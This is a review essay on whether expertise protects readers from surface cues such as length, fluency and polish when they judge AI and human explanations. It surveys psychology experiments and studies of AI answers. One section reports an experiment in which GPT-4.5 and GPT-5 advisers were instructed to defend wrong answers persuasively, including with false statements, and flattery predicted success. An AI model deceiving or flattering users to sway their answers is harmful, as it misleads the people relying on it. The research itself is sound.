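Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers use writing as a shortcut and that this shortcut is failing, but their data do not show that it misled anyone. The reviewers gave lower scores to AI-assisted papers with more complex writing, the opposite of what we would expect if complexity impressed them. Perhaps they noticed weak research despite the wording, or perhaps they recognised AI prose and marked it down. We cannot tell which from the data, because the reviewers' verdicts also served as the measure of quality. Complex writing also differs from fluent writing and is often harder to read.

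Habits can also change, as they did when Unkelbach's participants learned to distrust easily legible statements. Experts can learn to distrust polished AI prose more easily than novices, because they can recognise when a polished answer is wrong. This may be the best reason to expect experts to become suspicious of surface cues, but it applies only to those who have checked many AI answers in their own field.

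People with better information do not always use it in full. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. In the second half of the experiment, they saw each candidate's rating for personality fit, the most important of three factors, and learned that the AI did not have it. They made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Even so, they agreed with the AI in 77.3 per cent of final decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 per cent with brief reasoning and 81.7 per cent with extensive reasoning.

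Participants' accuracy rose by 18.2 points from the first half to the second when the AI gave no reasoning, 16.2 points when it gave brief reasoning, and 15.0 points when it gave extensive reasoning. Part of this difference may be because reasoning had already slightly improved accuracy in the first half, when participants knew no more than the AI. Agreement with the AI was almost the same whether it gave one line of reasoning or three, so the extra length does not seem to have made the reasoning more persuasive.

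These participants were not experts; they had one extra number per candidate and a few minutes' practice using it. Chen and colleagues suggest that domain experts could be less susceptible because they are more confident in their own knowledge, or more susceptible if the AI uses authoritative-sounding jargon from their field.

### Discounting and outweighing

If polish affects an expert's decisions less than a novice's, the expert may be discounting the polish, or may still be influenced by it but have evidence from the content that outweighs it. These two cases can look similar.

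In a hypothetical case, a novice and an expert each start out 70 per cent confident that an AI answer is right, or odds of 7 to 3. Both think right answers are twice as likely as wrong ones to come with a polished explanation. The novice cannot judge the content and relies on polish alone, which doubles the odds to 14 to 3 and raises the novice's confidence to 82 per cent.

The expert has seen an error that counts 20 to 1 against the answer, which lowers the odds that it is right to 7 to 60, or 10 per cent. Polish doubles these odds too, to 14 to 60, or 19 per cent. If both readers accept only answers they think are more than 75 per cent likely to be right, polish changes the novice's decision but not the expert's, even though both give it the same weight.

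Now suppose the answer concerns a point outside the expert's speciality, and the expert sees no error. The numbers are then the same as the novice's. The table also includes a second expert, who has learned to ignore polish.

| Belief that the answer is right | Expert sees an error: plain | Expert sees an error: polished | Nobody can check: plain | Nobody can check: polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
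| Novice | 70% | 82% | 70% | 82% |
| Expert who outweighs polish | 10% | 19% | 70% | 82% |
| Expert who discounts polish | 10% | 10% | 70% | 70% |

Expertise protects an evaluator from polished wording only when her evidence against the answer is strong. If she has only a vague misgiving, which counts 1.5 to 1 against the answer, she puts the chance that it is correct at 61 per cent when the wording is plain and 76 per cent when it is polished, and she accepts the polished answer. Experts probably have vague misgivings much more often than they clearly spot an error.

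Percentages can also mislead researchers about how much weight experts give to polish. A polished explanation raises the novice's belief by about 12 points and the expert's by about 8 when the expert has seen the error, but both give polish equal weight. The difference comes entirely from the percentage scale and disappears when the ratings are converted into odds.

Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that polish and content are separate pieces of evidence, which may not be true. An expert who has fully checked an answer has no reason to count its polish, because polish was only a hint about what she has now established for herself. But polish would still sway her on an answer she could not check. Polish may also influence how an expert judges the content. In the XT-100 experiment, the source influenced how people read ambiguous arguments, so polish might make an expert mistake a real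 error for a harmless simplification.

There is some reason to expect that experts more often outweigh surface cues with their own knowledge than discount the cues themselves. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues from psychological studies that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If that holds for surface cues, experts do better only where they have better evidence to rely on. But his argument concerns cognitive biases in general, and an expert who has often seen polished AI answers fail might still learn to distrust polish.

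### Testing the difference

To tell whether experts discount polish or outweigh it with stronger evidence, researchers would have to compare experts and novices on answers that neither group can check. If experts only outweigh polish, it should affect both groups equally, since the experts have no stronger evidence about these answers. If experts discount polish, it should affect them less. If it affected them more, they would probably have learned to trust polish through their experience with human colleagues.

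The answers could come from inside or outside the experts' field. For example, cardiologists and laypeople could judge an AI answer about how many patients took part in an obscure 1987 trial, or one about a point of shipping law. The trial question would show whether cardiologists distrust polished answers about medicine, and the shipping question would show whether they also distrust them on other subjects. The researchers would first need to confirm that nobody could check the answers. If nobody could, each group should accept wrong answers as often as right ones when the explanations are plain.

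Researchers should also ask for a probability, not just a decision. Suppose an expert accepts only answers she thinks are more than 85 per cent likely to be correct. If polish raised her belief in the uncheckable answer from 70 to 82 per cent, she would still reject it. Her decisions would make it look as if she discounted polish, when she was swayed by it but had a stricter threshold for accepting answers.

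### Traits that look like expertise

Domain experts often differ from novices in ways other than their knowledge of the subject, and some of those differences could by themselves make experts respond less to surface cues.

Familiarity with AI is the kind of expertise most likely to cause confusion. Someone who has used language models for years may know that they write confidently whether or not they are right, and may discount tone in every subject. That person would do well on the uncheckable answers but would still miss the flaw in a bad argument about momentum. A cardiologist who had never used a chatbot might spot a bad argument about the heart but be swayed by a confident tone on the uncheckable answers. Researchers therefore need to measure the two kinds of knowledge separately. Chen and colleagues, for example, gave their participants a short test of AI knowledge.

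General education may help people notice a circular argument or a contradiction in any field. In Goldman's terms, it helps them assess exoteric statements, those outside the specialist domain that a layperson may be able to check. But it doesn't give them the specialised facts they need to recognise a well-constructed wrong answer.

Confidence in one's own answer can be the trait that looks most like expertise. A novice who wrongly believes that a correct answer contains an error may treat that belief as 20-to-1 evidence against the answer, and polish will then affect the novice's decision as little as it affects the expert's. Researchers can tell the two apart only by counting right and wrong answers separately, because the expert rejects wrong answers while the overconfident novice also rejects right ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that confidence might protect experts, but it could also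 make them ignore good advice.

Need for cognition, a disposition to enjoy effortful thinking, should make people more likely to check an answer, but it does not give them the knowledge to check it well. On a question they can't settle, people who enjoy thinking may spend longer on the explanation without judging it any better.

Cantor and Marsh's design controls for several of these traits. Biologists and historians answered questions in both subjects, so each student was an expert on some questions and a novice on others. A person's education and enjoyment of thinking are the same across subjects, so neither can explain why the students did better in their own. An AI version could have both groups judge plain and polished answers in both subjects, including some that nobody could check. Familiarity with AI in general would also be the same across subjects, though a biologist may have seen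 more AI answers about biology. Confidence would still differ, since people usually feel surer in their own field, so the researchers would have to ask participants how sure they were of their own answers before showing them the AI's.

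## Expertise and surface cues in human-written texts

Long before AI systems wrote explanations, psychologists ran three well-known experiments on expert and novice readers. In one, researchers varied the length of a message. In another, they added irrelevant neuroscience to psychological explanations, and in the third, they added a meaningless equation to research abstracts. Each change impressed less knowledgeable readers and had little effect on more knowledgeable ones. But neuroscience and equations add content that an expert may recognise as irrelevant, whereas a writer can change a text's length without adding a claim.

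### Message length

Of the three experiments, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler's comes closest to testing a pure surface cue. The researchers gave 120 psychology students two minutes to list facts they believed about preserving the environment, and two more to list occasions when they had acted on the issue. They divided the students into 39 with fewer than four entries, 41 with four to six, and 40 with more than six. The score counted entries whether or not they were correct, so the top third had a lot to say about the environment but were not domain experts.

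One or two weeks later, each student read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preservation. His three arguments were either strong, citing sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, or weak, citing people such as a friend's father. The arguments were either about 160 words each or about half that. The long versions contained more detail, but students in a pretest found both lengths about equally strong and easy to understand.

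The table shows the students' opinions afterwards on a 15-point scale, where a higher number means less support for preservation. The average beforehand was 2.18.

| Knowledge of the issue | Strong arguments, long | Strong arguments, short | Weak arguments, long | Weak arguments, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Medium | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| High | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

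On average, the long version moved students with little knowledge 1.5 points further than the short one, compared with 0.2 points in the middle group and 0.1 in the most knowledgeable group. The most knowledgeable students responded to the quality of the arguments instead. Strong arguments moved them 1.1 points further than weak ones.

The evidence that knowledge reduced the effect of length is weaker than these averages suggest. Length had a statistically significant effect only in the low-knowledge group, but the effect did not differ significantly between groups (p < .17). A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95 per cent interval of −1.0 to 1.2 points for the effect of length on the most knowledgeable students, so they may have been nearly as susceptible as the students who knew least.

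The students also rated the speaker's expertise, and their ratings were higher when his message was long (p = .05). Their knowledge of the topic did not significantly change this effect. If anything, the effect was largest among the most knowledgeable students, who rated him 10.4 out of 15 on average after the long version and 8.2 after the short one. Students with little knowledge gave him about 9.5 after either version.

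This result fits outweighing better than discounting. The knowledgeable students seem to have given the speaker credit for a long message, but they had their own knowledge to weigh against his arguments. Wood and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The students might still have discounted the cue at a later step, by accepting that he was an expert without letting that affect their opinions.

Wood and colleagues found that the number of entries students listed about psychological research did not predict how far their opinions on the environment changed, so a general talent for recalling facts is unlikely to explain the effect of environmental knowledge. Commitment is harder to rule out, because students who listed more entries about the environment in a pretest also cared more about it, and past actions predicted opinion change better than beliefs did. Some of the "knowledgeable" students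 may have been committed environmentalists reading an argument they disliked.

Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Informational length and order of presentation as determinants of persuasion* that the cues and arguments in such earlier experiments often differed in how hard they were to process and in which came first. Students with little knowledge may therefore have relied on length because it was easier to judge than the arguments, and a simple piece of real evidence might have influenced them just as much. An earlier follow-up by Wood and Kallgren (1988), *Communicator Attributes and Persuasion*, studied the speaker's attributes instead of message length, so it does not settle whether length itself influenced them.

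### Irrelevant neuroscience

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) compared 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. Participants read descriptions of psychological findings and rated how satisfying they found an explanation of each.

One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge other people's knowledge, which only restates the finding. Some versions of each also attributed the error to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge.

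Novices, students and experts all preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience to bad explanations made them more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Experts rated good explanations with neuroscience lower than those without it.

The students were learning neuroscience, but irrelevant neuroscience still improved their opinion of circular explanations, which suggests that a little training may not help. Perhaps they knew enough to recognise "frontal lobe" and connect it with self-knowledge, but not enough to notice that naming a brain region does not explain the mistake.

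But there were only 22 students, and they did a different version of the experiment. Each student saw explanations both with and without neuroscience, while each novice or expert saw only one kind. The effect tends to be stronger when readers can compare the two, so the design may have exaggerated the students' susceptibility relative to the other groups. Neuroskeptic adds in *Critiquing a Classic* that the paper described its novices poorly, that the groups may have differed in more than their knowledge of neuroscience, and that the effects were small.

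*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from a much larger group, 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates surveyed in Göttingen between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 but barely changed that of the circular one, from −0.04 to 0.07.

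These students had some scientific training and were not impressed by neuroscience in the explanations. But they judged only one finding, which may be unusual. Online participants with a similar level of education showed much the same pattern for that finding. The ratings also varied a lot from one year's class to the next, and Väth and colleagues needed about 400 students to find a clear preference for the good explanation without neuroscience. The original 22 students each gave several ratings, which makes their results more reliable, but a different class might still have responded differently.

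### A wider range of expertise

Väth and colleagues' online study covered all 18 original findings. Its 430 participants, recruited through social media, emails and websites, described their education and expertise by choosing one of six options. Most rated four explanations, one of each type, from −3 to 3. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those who reported less expertise (p < .001).

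The last column of the table is calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. A value of 2 means neuroscience doubled the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale, and a value below 1 means it lowered the odds.

| Self-reported level | Participants | Effect of neuroscience on the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
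| General university degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

The decline in the last column is steady partly because the model assumes the six levels are equally spaced and fits a straight line through them, so it cannot show at which level resistance begins. The lower levels also measure schooling rather than knowledge of neuroscience, so some of the decline could come from general education.

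The experts were less impressed by the added neuroscience, but they weren't clearly better at telling good explanations from circular ones. Across all participants, good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, and this gap did not grow significantly with expertise. Some experts gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3.

Väth and colleagues suggest that experts may overestimate how well they understand their own field. Experts who already know why the curse of knowledge occurs may also fill in the reason that a circular explanation omits as they read it. Experienced mechanics similarly missed omissions in diagrams of car trouble.

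Other trained readers were much better at telling good explanations from bad ones. For *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, the expert participants rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. Differences in the materials or participants may explain the larger gap, so the online study alone does not establish that expertise fails to improve discernment.

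The basic effect on laypeople has held up reasonably well. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople's judgments. A broader version of the effect is less certain. Earlier research found that people preferred explanations with irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological phenomenon. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that did not reproduce this preference, though some used materials identical to the original ones. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers thought, or may be changing over time.

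### Why neuroscience is not a pure surface cue

According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the added neuroscience was irrelevant mainly because it restated in neuroscientific terms information already in the description of the finding. That makes it resemble padding. But Weisberg and colleagues found in 2015 that readers responded no differently to technical jargon than to a plain mention of the brain. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found a similar effect in other sciences when an explanation referred to a more basic level.

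Novices therefore seem to respond to the subject of the added sentence, as if a more basic science must explain more. Because this is a mistake about content, we may not be able to infer from it how they would respond to an explanation that is only longer or more fluent.

The added neuroscience lowered experts' ratings of good explanations in the original experiment and of bad ones in the online study, probably because they recognised the added sentence as irrelevant and counted it as a fault. This result is also hard to describe as either discounting or outweighing. If the experts had ignored the neuroscience, their ratings should have stayed the same. If they had given it the usual credit but had better evidence about the explanation, their ratings should still have risen a little.

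Neuroscientists can object to a misplaced claim about the frontal lobe, but we can infer little from this about how they would respond to fluency or a confident tone, because a smoothly written answer may contain no extra claim to object to.

### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether mathematics impresses people who are not trained in it. He recruited 200 American adults on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 88 per cent reported having a master's degree and the rest a PhD. Eriksson grouped them by the field of their degree but did not test their knowledge of mathematics.

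Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait in Australia and the other about how a criminal record affects Black and white job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one randomly chosen abstract. The sentence, adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times, presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Neither abstract mentioned anything that the equation's symbols could stand for.

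Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher they rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it. The intervals are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage of the abstract with the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
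| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The equation raised ratings by about a fifth of a standard deviation overall, and its effect differed significantly between fields (p = .006). Eriksson reports no effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. The result for medicine is weak evidence, because only 16 participants had medical degrees and the interval for them includes the average for humanities and social science.

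The two abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so participants with degrees in the humanities or social sciences were closer to being domain experts than the mathematicians and engineers were, though few of them may have studied either subject. The equation still impressed them more. Knowledge of mathematics seems to have protected readers better than knowledge of the subject of the research.

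The same could happen when an AI answer goes beyond an expert's speciality. A historian who can check every date in an answer about medieval wool prices may still be impressed by a regression formula that makes no sense. The added material in Weisberg and colleagues' 2008 experiment came from the experts' own speciality, so the experiment could not show how experts respond to material from a field they do not know.

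Experience of reading research did not weaken the equation's effect either, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Regular readers of research may have learned to associate equations with serious work, though Eriksson did not test this. He also notes that scientists and mathematicians may differ from other graduates in more than their mathematical training.

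We cannot tell from his results whether the scientists and mathematicians discounted the equation. Some may have ignored it, or they may have rated the paper higher for using mathematics and then lowered their rating by about as much because the equation made no sense. The average effect could also be close to zero if the equation impressed some readers and annoyed others. A better test would use an equation that looked relevant and that even a mathematician could not fault.

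### Differences from AI answers

The additions in these experiments were crude. A mathematician can easily pick out an equation for unexplained "sequential effects" at the end of an abstract about prisoners. But fluency and confident tone can run through a whole AI answer, leaving no single sentence for an expert to dismiss. None of the three experiments varied confident tone, and only Wood and colleagues isolated length.

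The texts were also short. Explanations in the neuroscience experiments were a few sentences long, and Eriksson's participants read two abstracts. An expert who can check every sentence of a short explanation may check only part of a long AI answer and judge the rest by its general appearance.

The participants also only gave an opinion, or rated their satisfaction or the quality of some research, and did not have to make a decision based on what they read. The meta-analysis of neuroscience explanations found stronger effects on satisfaction than on jury verdicts or on how convincing an explanation seemed. A cue that makes an explanation more satisfying may therefore have less influence on whether people act on it.

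The experiments also did not measure overreliance. A circular explanation of the curse of knowledge can contain only true statements, and a paper with a nonsensical equation in its abstract can still report sound research. A neuroscientist who rated the circular explanation poorly would have shown good judgment about explanations, but not that she would reject a wrong diagnosis or dose.

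## Experts and non-experts judging AI answers

Researchers can test expertise more directly with AI answers than with circular explanations or meaningless equations, because they can plant errors in the answers and count who accepts them. Few researchers have run that test on both experts and novices, and none of the comparisons below varied length, fluency or tone while keeping the content the same. The comparisons from 2023 and 2024 also used models that are now well out of date, so they count as early results.

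### Length against accuracy

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether people mind errors more than brevity. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length (about 50 or 100 words) and whether the answer was correct, contained factual errors, or contained spelling or grammar mistakes. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, and major ones were false claims or bad advice. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

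In Wu and Aji's study, 377 online crowd workers compared the answers in 5,280 pairs, and 20 "experts" compared a sample of 200 pairs. The experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but Wu and Aji deliberately left out questions that needed special knowledge and did not match the degrees to the questions. "Graduates" therefore describes these 20 people better than "domain experts".

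Elo ratings, a system from chess, turn the results of many such contests into points. An answer with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time. The table shows some of the ratings.

| | Crowd workers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

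The crowd workers preferred a long answer with several major errors to a correct short one. Their ratings imply that the long answer would win about 58 per cent of the time, counting ties as half a win. The graduates' ratings imply that the correct short answer would win about 69 per cent of the time. But the graduates rated a long answer with about three minor errors nearly the same as a correct short one.

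The graduates also favored long answers. Averaged over all the kinds of answer, long ones scored higher than short ones by 93 points among the crowd workers and 154 among the graduates. Correct answers scored higher than those with several major errors by 50 points among the crowd workers and 234 among the graduates. Length therefore affected the crowd workers' ratings nearly twice as much as major errors did, but affected the graduates' ratings only about two-thirds as much.

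The graduates seem to have given length plenty of weight, but errors outweighed it. Careless judgments push all ratings towards the middle, however, so the crowd workers may have cared more about length than their 93 points suggest. From how the judges' choices varied with length, Wu and Aji conclude that the graduates were less biased towards long answers than the crowd workers were, which is hard to reconcile with the ratings. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the graduates' comparisons, so chance may explain some of the disagreement.

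Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the crowd workers gave short answers with several major errors almost the same score as correct short ones, 955 points against 963, while the graduates gave them 787 and 1040. But on helpfulness, the graduates favoured length more strongly than the crowd workers did. They gave correct long answers 1208 points and correct short ones 979, while the crowd workers gave them 1045 and 983.

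Some of this preference for longer answers is reasonable. Wu and Aji's definition of helpfulness included the depth of the response, and a correct answer of 100 words is usually more helpful than one of 50. But the graduates also rated long answers with several major errors slightly more helpful (1015) than correct short ones (979), which is harder to defend. That difference could easily be chance, but one would expect the correct answers to score much higher.

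The graduates may also have caught more errors because they read more carefully. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, whereas the crowd workers could submit a choice after 20 seconds. The crowd workers studied by Hosking and colleagues also missed most of the factual errors that more careful checkers found.

### Reasons for preferring an answer

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) defined experts by their knowledge of the subject. They hired 13 people across seven fields, including biology, law and history, each with at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in their field. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. In each pair, either both answers were written by people or one was written by GPT-3. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph justifying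 their choice.

Xu and colleagues analysed 50 of these expert justifications and 50 by crowd workers from an earlier project, WebGPT. The crowd workers had compared human answers with those of a different model. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their justifications and the crowd workers in 20. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and 6 crowd workers. The crowd workers more often based their choice on conciseness or on specific details.

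One expert objected to an answer about blood clots because it said that blood thinners break up clots, which they cannot do. Few people without medical knowledge would notice this mistake. The WebGPT workers generally checked claims against a set of source documents, so they could miss mistakes that those documents did not cover.

The two sets of justifications are not fully comparable because they concerned different questions and the experts' were about three times as long, which gave the experts more room to mention accuracy. The reasons people give afterwards may also differ from what influenced their choice.

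In the first study, the graduates rewarded longer answers for helpfulness more than the crowd did. In the second, the experts wanted complete answers, while the crowd workers preferred concise ones. These early results contradict the idea that novices like length and experts do not. An expert who knows that a question has three parts will tend to choose the longer answer because it covers them all, while a novice who does not know what is missing may choose the answer that is quicker to read.

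Completeness can mislead experts too. GPT-3's explanation of why people go bald on top included a hormonal cause and the claim that hair at the sides is less exposed to the sun and other environmental factors. The expert preferred this answer to a human one because it gave two causes instead of one theory. Yet the expert also said that 95 per cent of baldness is genetic, which leaves little for the second cause to explain. The expert may have valued the second cause because it made the answer look complete.

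Experts and crowd workers named ease of understanding as the deciding factor equally often, and both groups named it more often than any other factor. It is the closest measure to fluency in these comparisons. However, the questions came largely from a forum for simple explanations, where experts have good reason to reward answers that a layperson could follow. Their preference for clear writing also does not show that clear writing makes them miss mistakes.

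In a follow-up by Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), people with degrees in the relevant subject compared GPT-4's answers with the most popular human answers to 698 Reddit questions. They preferred GPT-4's answer in 80.7 per cent of cases. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's fluency was one reason, but they did not vary fluency, and the experts also marked fewer problems in GPT-4's answers overall. The study had no novice group, so it is also unclear whether expertise made any difference. Several experts judged the same small sample of physics questions, and their preferences agreed no better than chance.

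### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive recent evidence, which comes from conversations. Its four experiments tested whether people learn to ignore an AI adviser that keeps misleading them.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. In one question, they had to work out on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half as big as on day 10 (the answer is day 9, not day 5). They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

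In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the company has since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to defend and to be as persuasive as possible, even if that meant making false statements. In the first four conversations, which established the adviser's record, a helpful adviser always defended the right answer, an unhelpful one always defended the wrong answer, and a mixed one defended each half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

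Participants in Experiment 1 (123 psychology students) learned the right answer after each conversation, while those in Experiment 2 (128 students) did not. In both, the last question was one the participant felt very unsure about. In Experiment 3, 420 students were assigned to receive feedback or not. Their last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser had to talk them out of a right answer. Some of these students saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, with no argument. Experiment 4 recruited adults in the United States online and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants defending an assigned answer. The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

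| | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3: hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3: hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| Experiment 4: AI adviser, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
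| Experiment 4: human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people relied less on an adviser that had misled them, though 61 per cent of the unsure students still followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched answers by chance. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. The unhelpful adviser's 10-point lead in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance.

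Trust generally started high and fell only when people learned of mistakes. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before GPT-5 had any track record, it persuaded 83 per cent of the participants who disagreed with it. Human advisers persuaded 50 per cent.

Experts may need feedback even though they can recognise an adviser's mistakes themselves. In Experiment 2, participants judged that the unhelpful adviser had been wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. These participants were mostly not experts, and a real expert may be surer.

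Even with feedback, people could not tell why an adviser was wrong. Participants in Experiment 1 thought the unhelpful adviser was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have followed instructions to mislead them.

### Arguments, hints and human advisers

In the last conversation of Experiment 3, arguments led 42 per cent of students to give up a right answer, while bare hints led 17 per cent to do so. But a conversation adds reasons and a chance to ask questions as well as length and fluent prose, so we cannot attribute the difference to any one surface cue.

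The arguments also seem to have helped students recognise right answers. The figures below cover cases in the first four conversations, which had no feedback, where the adviser disagreed with the student.

| | Acceptance of right answers | Acceptance of wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hint | 25% | 32% | −7 points |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 33 points |

Conversation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 16 points and of right answers by 56. This comparison is imperfect because all the right answers came from helpful advisers and all the wrong ones from unhelpful advisers. But the adviser's record had no detectable effect without feedback, so most of the gain in discernment probably came from the arguments. False answers are sometimes difficult to defend, and GPT-4.5 stopped defending the wrong answer about the sourdough in over half of the conversations where it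 had to.

GPT-5 was also more persuasive than the human advisers in Experiment 4. Its typical message was about four times as long as theirs, and it used mathematics in 59 per cent of conversations, compared with 13 per cent for people. It may have been more persuasive because its messages were longer, but also because its arguments were better. Even when people defended a right answer, they made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, in 35 per cent of conversations. GPT-5 did so in about 5 per cent.

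Across all four experiments, AI advisers that flattered participants were more likely to persuade them. Appeals to authority were associated with failure. Jones and colleagues did not assign these tactics at random, so an adviser may have appealed to authority because the participant was already resisting. But flattery in the adviser's first message predicted success even after the researchers accounted for several features of the participant's opening message.

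### Self-rated expertise and need for cognition

Participants also rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who gave themselves higher ratings had answered more questions correctly beforehand, but they were no harder to persuade (p = .40 across the three subjects). In probability, they were slightly easier to persuade (p = .036).

In the three experiments that measured enjoyment of effortful thinking (need for cognition), people who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt the adviser's answer. After a correction for testing ten traits, the trait's link to changes in confidence was significant (p = .009), but its link to changes of answer narrowly missed significance (p = .054). Jones and colleagues suggest that a willingness to think carefully may protect people more than expertise does.

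We can learn very little about real experts from these experiments, however. Only 3 per cent of the expertise ratings were "Advanced", while 19 per cent were "None". Given the number of participants, an average of at most about thirty people per subject were rated "Advanced". In the first two experiments, participants got 49 per cent of the initial questions right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, but a group of physicists would presumably have done better on the physics questions.

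The self-ratings were also only weakly related to knowledge. For someone who got about half of the questions right, each extra unit of self-rated expertise was associated with an increase in accuracy of less than two percentage points. Such a measure could almost entirely hide an effect of real expertise on persuasion.

The design also removed much of an expert's advantage, because knowledge protects people partly by making them right more often to begin with. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each participant had answered two correctly and two incorrectly. An expert who had missed only a few of the 30 questions would therefore have spent half of these conversations on ones she had missed.

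The result also combines resistance to right advice with resistance to wrong advice. If expertise made people harder to persuade of wrong answers and easier to persuade of right ones, the two effects could cancel out and expertise would appear to have no effect. The result for need for cognition is ambiguous for the same reason, since people who enjoy thinking may have been better at telling right advice from wrong, or may just have resisted both more.

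The better evidence that knowledge helps comes from the participants' confidence in their first answers. Among people who were wrong at first, advisers arguing for the right answer persuaded an estimated 83 per cent of those who were 50 per cent confident and 77 per cent of those who were 90 per cent confident. Among people who were right at first, advisers arguing for the wrong answer persuaded 82 per cent of those who were 50 per cent confident but only 60 per cent of those who were 90 per cent confident. Confidence therefore made people harder to persuade mainly when they were right. They may have known something that helped them resist, or the adviser may have had the weaker case.

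Confidence alone is a poor measure of expertise, because 45 per cent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. The 30 initial questions could have provided a better one. The researchers could score each participant on the questions that participant did not discuss, then check whether higher scorers accepted fewer wrong answers and at least as many right ones.

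### Clinicians and explained advice

Doctors and pharmacists are much more clearly experts than students who rate their own expertise, but most of the research on them concerns AI explanations in general, not the length, fluency or tone of those explanations. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians from before April 2023. Explanations raised trust in five studies, had no significant effect in three and had mixed effects in two. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten.

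In one study, 70 per cent of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust in a system, but this does not show whether they could still recognise its mistakes.

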